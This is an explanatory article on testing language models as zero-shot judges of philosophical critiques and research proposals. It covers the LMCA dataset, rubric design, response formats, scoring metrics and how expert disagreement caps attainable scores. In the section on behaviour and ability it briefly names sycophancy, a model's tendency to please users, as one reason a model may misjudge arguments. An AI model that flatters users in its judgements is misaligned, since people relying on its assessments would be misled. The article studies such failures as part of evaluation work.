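# Zero-shot evaluation of language models on expert judgement tasks

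## What does it mean to ask a model for an expert judgement without examples?

Zero-shot evaluation on expert judgement tasks tests a language model on questions that have no answer key. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. The tester gives the model something to judge, such as a philosophical argument or a research proposal, and asks it for a score without providing solved examples or training it further. The tester then compares the model's score with a standard, usually the judgements of people who know the subject. A model used this way is called a model judge.

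An expert judgement task has no accessible answer key, and skilled people may reasonably reach different conclusions. Many hard questions are not of this kind. Whether a fast method exists for factoring large numbers is a very hard question, but mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a narrower class of tasks, which it calls conceptual questions. Nobody can realistically find the true answer to these questions, and no method for finding it is widely accepted, but people still make progress by arguing. Free will is a standard example. Choosing which proposal to fund is a less pure case because some of the facts eventually become known, but the panel has only its judgement when it decides.

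How well models do this matters in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that much of the work people hope AI will do on the risks of AI gives no usable empirical feedback. Models tend to be worse at work that nobody can check by experiment or proof.

### Instructions, examples and training

A prompt is the text that a tester gives a model. In zero-shot prompting, it contains an instruction and sometimes a rubric (written instructions that define each score), but no solved examples. Few-shot prompting adds a small number of solved examples to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Adaptation means fitting a model to the task with solved examples, whether in the prompt or in training.

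*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints a translation example from the paper that introduced GPT-3. The zero-shot prompt is an instruction to translate English into French, followed by the word "cheese". The few-shot prompt adds a few English words with their French equivalents between the instruction and "cheese". Similarly, a zero-shot prompt for judging critiques of an argument contains an instruction to score a critique from 0 to 1, and a few-shot prompt also includes some other critiques with the scores that experts gave them.

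In 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* used "zero-shot" to describe testing GPT-2 on tasks without training it on data specific to them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in the GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term for prompts that contain a natural-language instruction but no demonstrations. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that performance could still vary widely in that setting. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

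For today's models, the usable sense of "zero-shot" is the GPT-3 one, which describes only what is in the prompt. A company may have trained its model on thousands of grading exercises, and outsiders would rarely know. Cooper and colleagues similarly say of their own tests that it is hard to predict what a plain prompt will elicit without knowing how companies tune their models.

A prompt with a long rubric is still zero-shot, because the rubric states a standard without showing an expert applying it to a real item, as a solved example would. A bare instruction can leave a task badly underspecified. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, and gave the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200m dash, where even a person might not know which columns to include. Similarly, a request for a score between 0 and 1 means little until someone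 defines what 0.5 stands for. In the rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote, an overall score of 0.5 means that the critique poses a significant problem for the position and has no extremely obvious answer. The human raters also worked from written definitions.

The line between zero-shot and few-shot prompts is a little blurry. That same rubric contains an invented case, in which someone argues that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially dangerous and a critic objects that it does not *necessarily* make them so. Under the rubric, the critique should score very low on centrality because it attacks a claim that nobody made. This is nearly a worked example, and a tester who uses such a rubric ought to mention it. It still seems fair to count the prompt as zero-shot, since the case illustrates one rule and comes without a set of expert scores. A procedure that Cooper and colleagues described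 in 2026 is clearly few-shot, because it gives a model the same rubric together with three rated critiques of a position and asks it to rate a fourth.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The is/ought problem, which goes back to David Hume, is whether a conclusion about what someone ought to do can follow from premises that only describe how things are. One item in the 2025 dataset offers a cheeky way across, with characters borrowed from P. G. Wodehouse:

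1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look descriptive. Premise 1 states what somebody believes, and premise 2 is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion is a moral claim, and it must be true if the premises are true.

A critic replies that the argument is valid but doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three of the paper's authors rated this critique, as did Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model.

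| Dimension | What it measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | how well a reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
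| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | whether it sticks to one point | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The critique fails because premise 1 only mentions an "ought". It reports Aunt Dahlia's state of mind, so its truth depends only on her psychology. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations, or that Bertie should stay away from Madeline, can accept it without contradiction. The moral commitment enters with premise 2. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is about what Bertie ought to do, so anyone who grants that all her beliefs are true has granted a moral claim. Another critique in the dataset places the fault in premise 2, and the same three experts gave it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 overall. The two critiques open in almost the same words and both conclude that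 the argument does not get from "is" to "ought". They differ in which premise they blame, so a judge who goes by the conclusion, or by the confident tone, cannot tell them apart.

*More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (Nelson, 2007) traces this kind of argument to a 1988 article by Toomas Karmo, who credited it to Danny Mond. In Karmo's version, everything Alfie says is true, and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere. According to *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen, 1998), Karmo accepted that the sentence reporting what Alfie says is not ethical, but held that the sentence "everything Alfie says is true" is ethical if Alfie has in fact said something ethical. Maitzen rejects Karmo's general theory of ethical sentences and offers a different derivation that he thinks does cross the gap. Philosophers still dispute whether the gap can be crossed, but we can see that the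 critique of premise 1 fails without settling that question. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset in the hope that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often still agree about whether a particular argument works.

Claude Opus 4's written reasoning came close to the right answer. It described premise 1 as a statement about a belief and called it "grammatically descriptive". It then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what the belief is about, and labelled this a well-known fallacy. This is a mistake because a premise that reports a belief about an "ought" does not itself assert one. The response includes no check of this step, such as whether premise 1 could be true if Bertie had no obligation. Premise 2 appears in the opening summary but is not used in the scoring.

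If the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its scores, the overall score followed mechanically from the others. The rubric anchors the overall score to strength multiplied by centrality. The model gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for centrality and answered 0.9 overall, while two of the experts gave it 0 for strength and 1 for centrality. The model applied the scale properly but misjudged the critique. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors on the dataset, but they also call it a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking. Newer models do better on tests of this kind.

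### What a verdict can be held against

Calling the 0.9 an error requires a criterion to compare the verdict with. In the Aunt Dahlia case, the criterion was a set of expert ratings. The research organisation Epoch AI, which republishes results on a later version of the dataset, reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. The great advantage of expert ratings is that they are available for anything an expert is willing to rate. But they also make the experts right by definition, so if all the raters share a blind spot, a model that avoids it loses marks. The is/ought item mostly avoids this problem because a reader can independently check the reasoning against the critique, but many items will be harder to check.

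Later outcomes are another possible criterion. If a model ranks research proposals, a tester can wait and see which projects produce something. That result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals, but it arrives late and involves a good deal of luck, and nobody learns what the unfunded projects would have found. In the Aunt Dahlia example, no future event will show whether the critique was sound.

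A tester can also check whether a model's verdicts are consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues do this in a benchmark named ACCoRD. They ask one instance of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another instance of the same model for the probability that A and B are both true. A can't be less probable than A and B together, so if the model gives A the lower probability, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing anything about A or B. Their published index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand. In the is/ought case, a tester could ask separately how likely it is that premise 1 is purely descriptive and how likely it is that the critique of premise 1 succeeds. These can't both be true, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than one. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a model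 that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy both constraints without judging anything.

### Behaviour and ability

Someone who reads that Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to a worthless critique might want to know how the model behaves when people ask it plainly. An editor who pastes submissions into a chat window with a short instruction needs to know this. A zero-shot score comes close to measuring it directly, as long as the tester's prompt resembles the editor's. The editor isn't going to write a cleverer prompt, so it doesn't matter to them whether the model could have done better with one.

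If the reader instead wants to know what the model can do, the same 0.9 is poor evidence, because too many explanations fit it. The model may be unable to distinguish mentioning an "ought" from asserting one. It may be able to, as the remark about grammar suggests, but have done too little reasoning in this case. Training may also have pushed it towards praise. Cooper and colleagues mention sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, as one reason why a more capable model could be a worse judge. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, a study of tasks with ambiguous success criteria, criticises current evaluations more generally for combining distinct kinds of failure in one score.

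Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to perform at its best, and the elicitation gap is the difference between its performance under a given prompt and its performance after stronger elicitation. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* lists the development of prompts to bring out models' "full conceptual reasoning abilities" as a separate task alongside the dataset. Cooper and colleagues found that, with few-shot prompting, models can reason much more thoroughly and avoid some failures like the Aunt Dahlia one, though not all. Where few-shot prompting removed a failure, results from the plain prompt had understated what the model could do. A better prompt or fine-tuning might yet remove the remaining failures, so it is still unclear whether the model lacks the ability to avoid them.

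The arithmetic result from 2022 shows how far a model's score without added prompting can fall below what the model can do. The model scored 17.7% when given only the question, which is what a user would get by typing it in. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score by 61 points, so 17.7% underestimated what the same weights could do by at least that much. Adding eight ordinary solved problems instead raised it only to 33.8%, so stronger elicitation did not require examples.

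A low score does not always mean that a model could do better with a different prompt. Kojima and colleagues found that their step-by-step instruction brought no gain on commonsense questions. But on one of those tests, StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the wording of the prompt for the final answer made a large difference. Without the step-by-step instruction, the model scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with another. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the 12.7% reflected how the model responded to that prompt and can hardly have measured what it knew.

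## How is such a test built and scored?

To test a model's judgement, researchers collect items, have experts rate them, write the model's instructions and decide what form its answer should take. They then run the model, extract an answer from its text and compare that answer with the experts'. Any of these steps can change the final score even if the model's judgement stays the same. The dataset behind the Aunt Dahlia example, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is a good case to follow because its makers describe both their procedure and its weaknesses in detail.

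### Choosing the items

Each LMCA item pairs a position text with a critique of it. For the 2025 version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of their 442 positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from older datasets. Models wrote most of the text for 68, and the researchers wrote 27 by hand. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI.

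Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them, and picked out critiques on which those judges disagreed. They added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This finds hard items efficiently, since a critique that every judge dismisses doesn't help tell the judges apart. But because of this selection, an LMCA score does not estimate how often a model would judge critiques correctly in ordinary use.

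The researchers warn about a confound, a feature that varies with quality and can be mistaken for it. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. The researchers suspect a judge could do well on the dataset just by picking up on these differences.

A zero-shot judge is less exposed to this than a model trained on the dataset, because it has had no chance to learn which style goes with which marks. It may even favour the wrong style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B before fine-tuning. One part of the test data contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. It may take fluent, confident prose for a sign of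 quality. The difference may also come from how the critiques were selected, since some weak ones entered the dataset because model judges had overrated them. Qwen's ratings barely changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, so particular phrases can't explain the high marks. A confident tone still might, since it could survive rewording.

### Getting the experts' ratings

LMCA's raters see a position and a critique without the source. Some early ratings predate this rule, and the researchers later had to hide their topic tags too, because they had started using some that could influence a rater. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that it is often obvious when a model wrote a critique.

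Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version would have taken about 240 hours. Emery Cooper, the primary rater, did 946 of them, and the next most active rater did 211. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are still only about one and a half ratings per critique, so for many items the "expert view" is the view of one careful person.

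The raters first work independently. If their scores for an item differ widely, they discuss it, and anyone who has overlooked something can add a new rating with a note explaining why. In a trial on 52 critiques, raters were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. The original ratings stay in the record, so a tester can use either first impressions or considered ratings as the criterion. Considered ratings are probably closer to the truth, but an editor working alone would produce something more like first impressions.

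Emery Cooper also compared her ratings with those of the strongest model judges and rechecked the largest disagreements. This catches slips, but it lets models influence the ratings they are later scored against. It also misses any mistake that she and the models share. In the trial, seeing the models' judgements seemed to add little beyond the benefit of checking again, so their influence may be small.

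### From the rubric to the prompt

The LMCA rubric defines some of the seven scores in the Aunt Dahlia table almost mathematically. Suppose the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because Z would fall from 75% to 50% if X were false. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives one sixth, which is how much of the position the critique refutes. This matches the probabilities, since lowering X to 25% lowers Z to 62.5%, which is one sixth less than 75%.

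The target of a real critique is rarely so clear. Someone might object that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that every voting system must meet. If it does fail the criterion but the criterion is unimportant, one rater could reasonably call the objection central but weak, and another could call it strong but peripheral. The product of centrality and strength is low either way, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score models.

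The rubric also covers cases where reasonable raters might otherwise disagree. An appeal to authority does not raise a critique's strength score. If a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Adding a bad argument to a critique usually lowers its correctness score but not its strength score.

The model's prompt may leave out some of these rules. The 2025 paper's plain prompt for overall ratings presents the argument and the critique, explains what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, and asks the model to think step by step before giving one number in a fixed format. It reuses most of the rubric's passage on the overall score but omits the other six definitions and the general guidance. If a model then rewards a critique for pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, it breaks a rule that only the human raters were given.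 The test therefore partly measures whether the model's own standards already match the rubric.

Appendix G of the LMCA dataset paper prints the prompt for the overall score, which was used to rank models by ranking error. The paper's seven-score results, such as Claude Opus 4's response to the Aunt Dahlia critique, required another prompt, for which it prints only the rubric. This is why two later studies seem to disagree about whether the original prompt is available. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* took its prompt from Appendix G. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used LMCA to check whether training models to avoid risk had affected their reasoning. They describe the prompt for all seven dimensions as unreleased, so they wrote their own around a condensed rubric, and they warn against comparing their absolute results with the published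 ones.

### Choosing a response format

The simplest format is a single score, such as a number between 0 and 1. It needs only one answer per item and works when there is nothing to compare the item with. But one judge's 0.7 may be another's 0.5, and a judge who gives 0.7 to every decent critique can't say which is best. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) argues that such ratings have inherent limitations. LMCA's human raters found the middle of the strength scale, from about 0.2 to 0.8, harder to use precisely than the ends, and they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for a gap of less than 0.3.

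In a pairwise choice, the model says which of two items is better. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks, includes both tasks in which a model rates an argument on a quality such as reasonableness and tasks in which it decides whether one argument is better or worse than another on the same topic. Pairwise choice requires no shared scale, but the better argument may still be poor. The format is also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), an answer gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its score is the average over the two orders. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gives both answers 0.5, which removes the bias but provides no information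 about which answer is better.

Scoring two items side by side adds another source of noise. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same item may get a different score depending on which item it is paired with.

A tester who wants a full ranking can put all the items in one prompt, but long lists quickly become impractical. *ArgBench* leaves out this kind of task because it would exceed the benchmark's 1,024-token input limit (a token is a word or part of one). The tester can instead ask the model to compare two items at a time and build the ranking from its answers. Ten proposals make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if each pair is asked in both orders, and the answers may be inconsistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices are non-transitive, and no ranking agrees with all of them.

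Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, dealt with this by borrowing the Elo system from chess. Every item starts with a rating of about 1,000. An item rated $e_A$ should beat one rated $e_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the probability that it would have lost. It gains 16 points if the two were rated equally, but only about 3 if it was the favourite by 400 points. The ratings always produce an order, even from inconsistent choices, but they take more computation than asking about each item once. Yoon and colleagues found that results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, and each round took about as much computation as asking about every item once. On a test of whether clinical abstracts supported a claim, the tournament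 raised a small model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, from 0.502 to 0.667. However, they used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off, so some of that gain may come from fitting the cut-off to the data.

The last format uses the model's token probabilities instead of its written answer. Before a model writes its next token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. For *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If a model gives 60% to the digit 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 2, its expected rating is 4.8 + 2.1 + 0.2 = 7.1, or 0.79 after division by 9. The most likely digit alone would give 0.89. The expected rating allows finer distinctions than ten digits do, and it is the same every time.

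Very different distributions can also produce the same average. A model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 9 gets the same 4.5 as one that splits it between 4 and 5, although the first model's ratings would call the critique either worthless or excellent. The model may also have been unlikely to write a digit at all. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), where models rated statements from 1 to 6, the researchers added up the probabilities of the six digits and discarded any rating for which the total was below 20%. They also had to add a space to the end of the prompt for models without instruction training, because those models would otherwise produce the space before the digit and the tester would be reading the probabilities one step too early.

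Reading the probabilities at once also means the model can't write out its reasoning first. In a small comparison, this made little difference for Qwen 3.6-27B, which had a ranking error of 0.108 with immediate ratings and 0.100 with step-by-step answers. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, which had an error of 0.065 with immediate ratings and 0.050 with step-by-step answers. The researchers had no access to that model's probabilities, so they approximated them with the average of eight quick ratings from 0 to 99. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a similar trade-off in testing generally, where scoring by probabilities is fully repeatable but having the model write an answer is closer to real use.

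### Sampling and reading off the answer

When a model writes an answer, it normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce 0.4 on one run and 0.6 on the next, which makes a metric computed from a single run noisy. A tester can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, or average several runs. Dhoot and colleagues set the temperature to zero on LMCA. The researchers who trained the judge averaged three runs for step-by-step answers. According to Epoch AI, the public LMCA results come from running each model with its company's default sampling settings and the maximum available token limit and reasoning effort.

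A program then has to find the rating in the response. RLHF Book notes that this step has caused formatting bugs, which have become more complex as models have begun to act as agents. In one of their multiple-choice tests, Dhoot and colleagues accepted a response only if the phrase "FINAL ANSWER:" appeared exactly once, so a model that gave the correct answer twice in this form would fail. On another set of tests, they replaced their usual extraction program with a stricter one, and the recorded answer changed in 110 of 6,432 cases. They checked 12 of the changes by hand and judged 10 to be clear corrections and 2 ambiguous. The changes affected only 1.7% of answers, but that can matter when two models have similar scores.

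Cutting responses off at a token limit is a much bigger problem. Dhoot and colleagues at first allowed 1,024 tokens for each LMCA response, which had to include the model's reasoning about a critique and then seven scores. Almost all responses from Google's Gemma models fit within the limit, but most from Qwen3.8-27B were cut off in the middle of the reasoning. The researchers ran Qwen again with 4,096 tokens on a smaller set of 324 critiques, and left Qwen out of their main LMCA results because the two sets were not comparable.

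A less careful tester could have published a score for Qwen from the first run. Suppose a model's finished answers have an average loss of 0.30, where 1 is the worst possible, and the token limit cuts off 60% of its answers. If the tester counts each missing answer as a loss of 1, the average rises to 0.72 and the model appears to judge very badly. If the tester drops the missing answers, the average stays at 0.30 but covers only the critiques on which the model reasoned briefly, which may be the easy ones. Neither figure measures how well the model judges the critiques on which it reasoned for longer. Both methods are common, and Dhoot and colleagues used each of them, excluding unreadable answers on LMCA but counting them as wrong on two tests of general knowledge and science.

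The same study shows that dropping unreadable answers can also produce an impressive number. The researchers gave models 64 tokens to pick an option in a set of short scenarios. Some fine-tuned Gemma models began a worked calculation instead and usually reached the limit before naming an option. One of them scored 1.000 on a measure of how often it chose a particular answer to a decision puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues warn against reading this figure as a rate, because so few of the answers were readable. Any tester can help readers avoid this mistake by publishing the share of answers that the program could read.

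### Scoring the answers

Once every item has an expert score $e_i$ and a model score $m_i$, the tester needs a rule for comparing them. Exact match is the share of items on which the two scores are identical. It suits labels such as "accept" and "reject" but is too harsh for fine scales, where 0.34 and 0.35 would count as a disagreement.

Cohen's kappa also works on labels, and it corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from how often each judge uses each label, then

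$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose experts reject 90 of 100 submissions and a model rejects all 100. Exact match is 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - e_i|$$

Mean absolute error shows how far off a typical rating is, but it depends heavily on how a model uses the scale. A judge who knows nothing about the arguments can still do fairly well by guessing the average score. Squaring the errors, as some testers do, also rewards hedging. Cooper and colleagues consider a case in which every expert score is 0 or 1 and a model is right 80% of the time. If the model answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16, although its opinions are the same. In 2025, only a few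 frontier models had a lower squared error on LMCA than someone would get by giving every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (m_i - \bar m)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i - \bar m)^2 \, \sum (e_i - \bar e)^2}}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar e$ are the averages. An $r$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. If a model adds 0.3 to every score or halves every score, $r$ does not change. The LMCA results that Epoch AI republishes are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100.

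The 2025 paper's main measure was a weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends only on how the model orders the critiques, not on the exact scores it gives them. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the loss is zero if the model and the expert agree on which is better. If they disagree, the loss is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if the model scores the critiques equally, it is half that difference. The researchers average the loss over the pairs for each position and then over positions. The weighting makes sense because an expert who gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 has hardly expressed a preference, and misordering that pair adds a loss of only 0.02. The weighting also makes losses look small. A judge that answered at random scored 0.173 on LMCA, so a loss of 0.15 is close to guessing. Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones, so the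 measure could use only 255 positions in 2025.

To score all seven dimensions, the researchers also defined a combined loss, which is a weighted sum of absolute errors. The weights are 0.5 for the overall score, 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, since the other ratings of an unintelligible critique mean little. On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, and matched on the rest. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

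### One set of ratings, two winners

Suppose experts rate three critiques of a position 0, 0.35 and 1. Model A gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and model B gives them 0.1, 0 and 1. The table also includes a judge who gives every critique 0.35 without reading it. For the last two rows, a score above 0.5 counts as "accept".

| Measure | Model A | Model B | 0.35 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
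| Weighted pairwise ranking error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.117 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Exact match on accept or reject | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Cohen's kappa on accept or reject | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model A ranks the critiques correctly, so its ranking error is zero, but its scores are much too high. Its errors of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1 average 0.35, slightly worse than the judge who read nothing. Model B's errors of 0.1, 0.35 and 0 average 0.15, but it ranks the worthless critique above the middling one. The experts' scores for those two differ by 0.35, and dividing by the three pairs gives a ranking error of 0.117.

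Model A's problem is easy to fix. Its correlation is just short of 1, so stretching its scale turns its scores into about 0.01, 0.34 and 1.00, almost exactly the experts' scores. Cooper and colleagues suggest this kind of recalibration for some purposes, so that models and experts spread their scores similarly. But it requires knowing how the experts scored, which makes it a mild form of adaptation, so a tester should report the results from before and after. Stretching can't fix model B's scores because it never changes the order of the items.

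The better choice depends on how the editor will use the ratings. An editor with room for two critiques should use model A, because model B ranks the worthless one second. If the editor instead publishes every critique rated above 0.5, model B is better, because model A rates all three above that threshold.

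## What counts as a good score when the experts disagree?

The comparison of models A and B treated the experts' scores as correct. But experts disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings, so even a judge who made no mistakes could not match them all. A correlation of 0.6 with the experts may be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy their ratings are.

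### The best score a perfect judge could expect

Suppose that every item has a true score, and that an expert's rating is the true score plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings, $\rho$, is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the errors. Nobody can observe the true scores, but if two experts make independent errors of the same typical size, their ratings should correlate at $\rho$. This correlation is therefore an estimate of the reliability.

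A perfect judge gives every item its true score. Its expected correlation with one expert is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_n^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

This is the ceiling, the highest correlation that any judge could expect. It is a special case of the attenuation formula, which describes how noise weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_e}$$

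In this formula, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that the model's and the experts' ratings would have without noise, and $\rho_m$ and $\rho_e$ are the reliabilities of the model's and the experts' ratings, respectively. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.56, a perfect judge's ratings should correlate with either expert's at $\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.75. This ceiling is higher than 0.56 because a perfect judge makes no errors, so only one expert's errors weaken the correlation.

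Averaging several experts cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ experts:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies both formulas to experts whose judgements correlate at 0.56 with each other. The last column is for another equally noisy expert whose judgements are not included in the average.

| Experts in the average | Reliability of the average | Perfect judge | One more expert |
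|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people and models rate the properties of concepts, used this method with eight ratings per item. It divided the model's correlation by the ceiling and described a result of 1 as human-level agreement. This standard is harder to meet than its name suggests, because only a perfect judge would be expected to reach 1. In the table, an additional expert would score 0.75 after the same division, however many experts the average includes.

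A tester can estimate the reliability of a large panel by splitting it in half. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compared what words mean to people and to models, split about 30 raters per word at random 1,000 times and correlated the two halves. The Spearman-Brown formula then gave a reliability of 0.924 for the full panel on abstract words, and a separate analytical estimate gave 0.941. Panels of 30 are rare when the raters have to be experts.

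The ceiling also depends on which items are tested. If a tester adds some obviously terrible proposals, the true scores spread out, the experts agree more and the ceiling rises, even though the experts are no better at judging. A high ceiling doesn't show that the experts are right either, because the formulas count any mistake the experts share as part of the true score.

Cooper and colleagues estimated a ceiling for LMCA without assuming random errors. In their trial on 52 critiques, the raters spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their scores and then revised them. The researchers treated the average of the final ratings as the truth and measured how far Emery Cooper's first ratings were from it. On the combined loss, where lower is better, a judge who gave those final averages would have a loss of 0.126 against her first ratings. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025,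 had a loss of 0.206, so a perfect judge would still have had about three fifths of GPT-5's loss.

The perfect judge's loss fell to 0.079 when measured against the ratings that Cooper had rechecked before the discussion. A second look by the same person thus removed more than a third of the apparent noise, which is encouraging for anyone who has only one expert. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the final average includes Cooper's own revised ratings.

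### Do models agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other?

Researchers who use model judges often defend them by saying that a model agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) made this argument for judges of research proposals. Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. Scores from the three best of the five model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores. The paper concluded that model judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

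The comparison favors the models because each expert was compared with one other person, while each model was compared with the average of two people, which is less noisy. The table shows that a third expert as good as the first two should have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average, whereas the best model judge reached 0.59. The same calculation in reverse converts the models' correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average into about 0.45 to 0.52 with a single expert, which is below the 0.56 between the two experts.

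The shortfall is small, and 50 proposals are too few to establish it. A single correlation of 0.56 on 50 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.73, though this study averaged over several dimensions, which narrows the interval somewhat. The study leaves open whether the best judge is as good as a third expert. Its prompts for judging novelty included a solved example, so the judging was not purely zero-shot.

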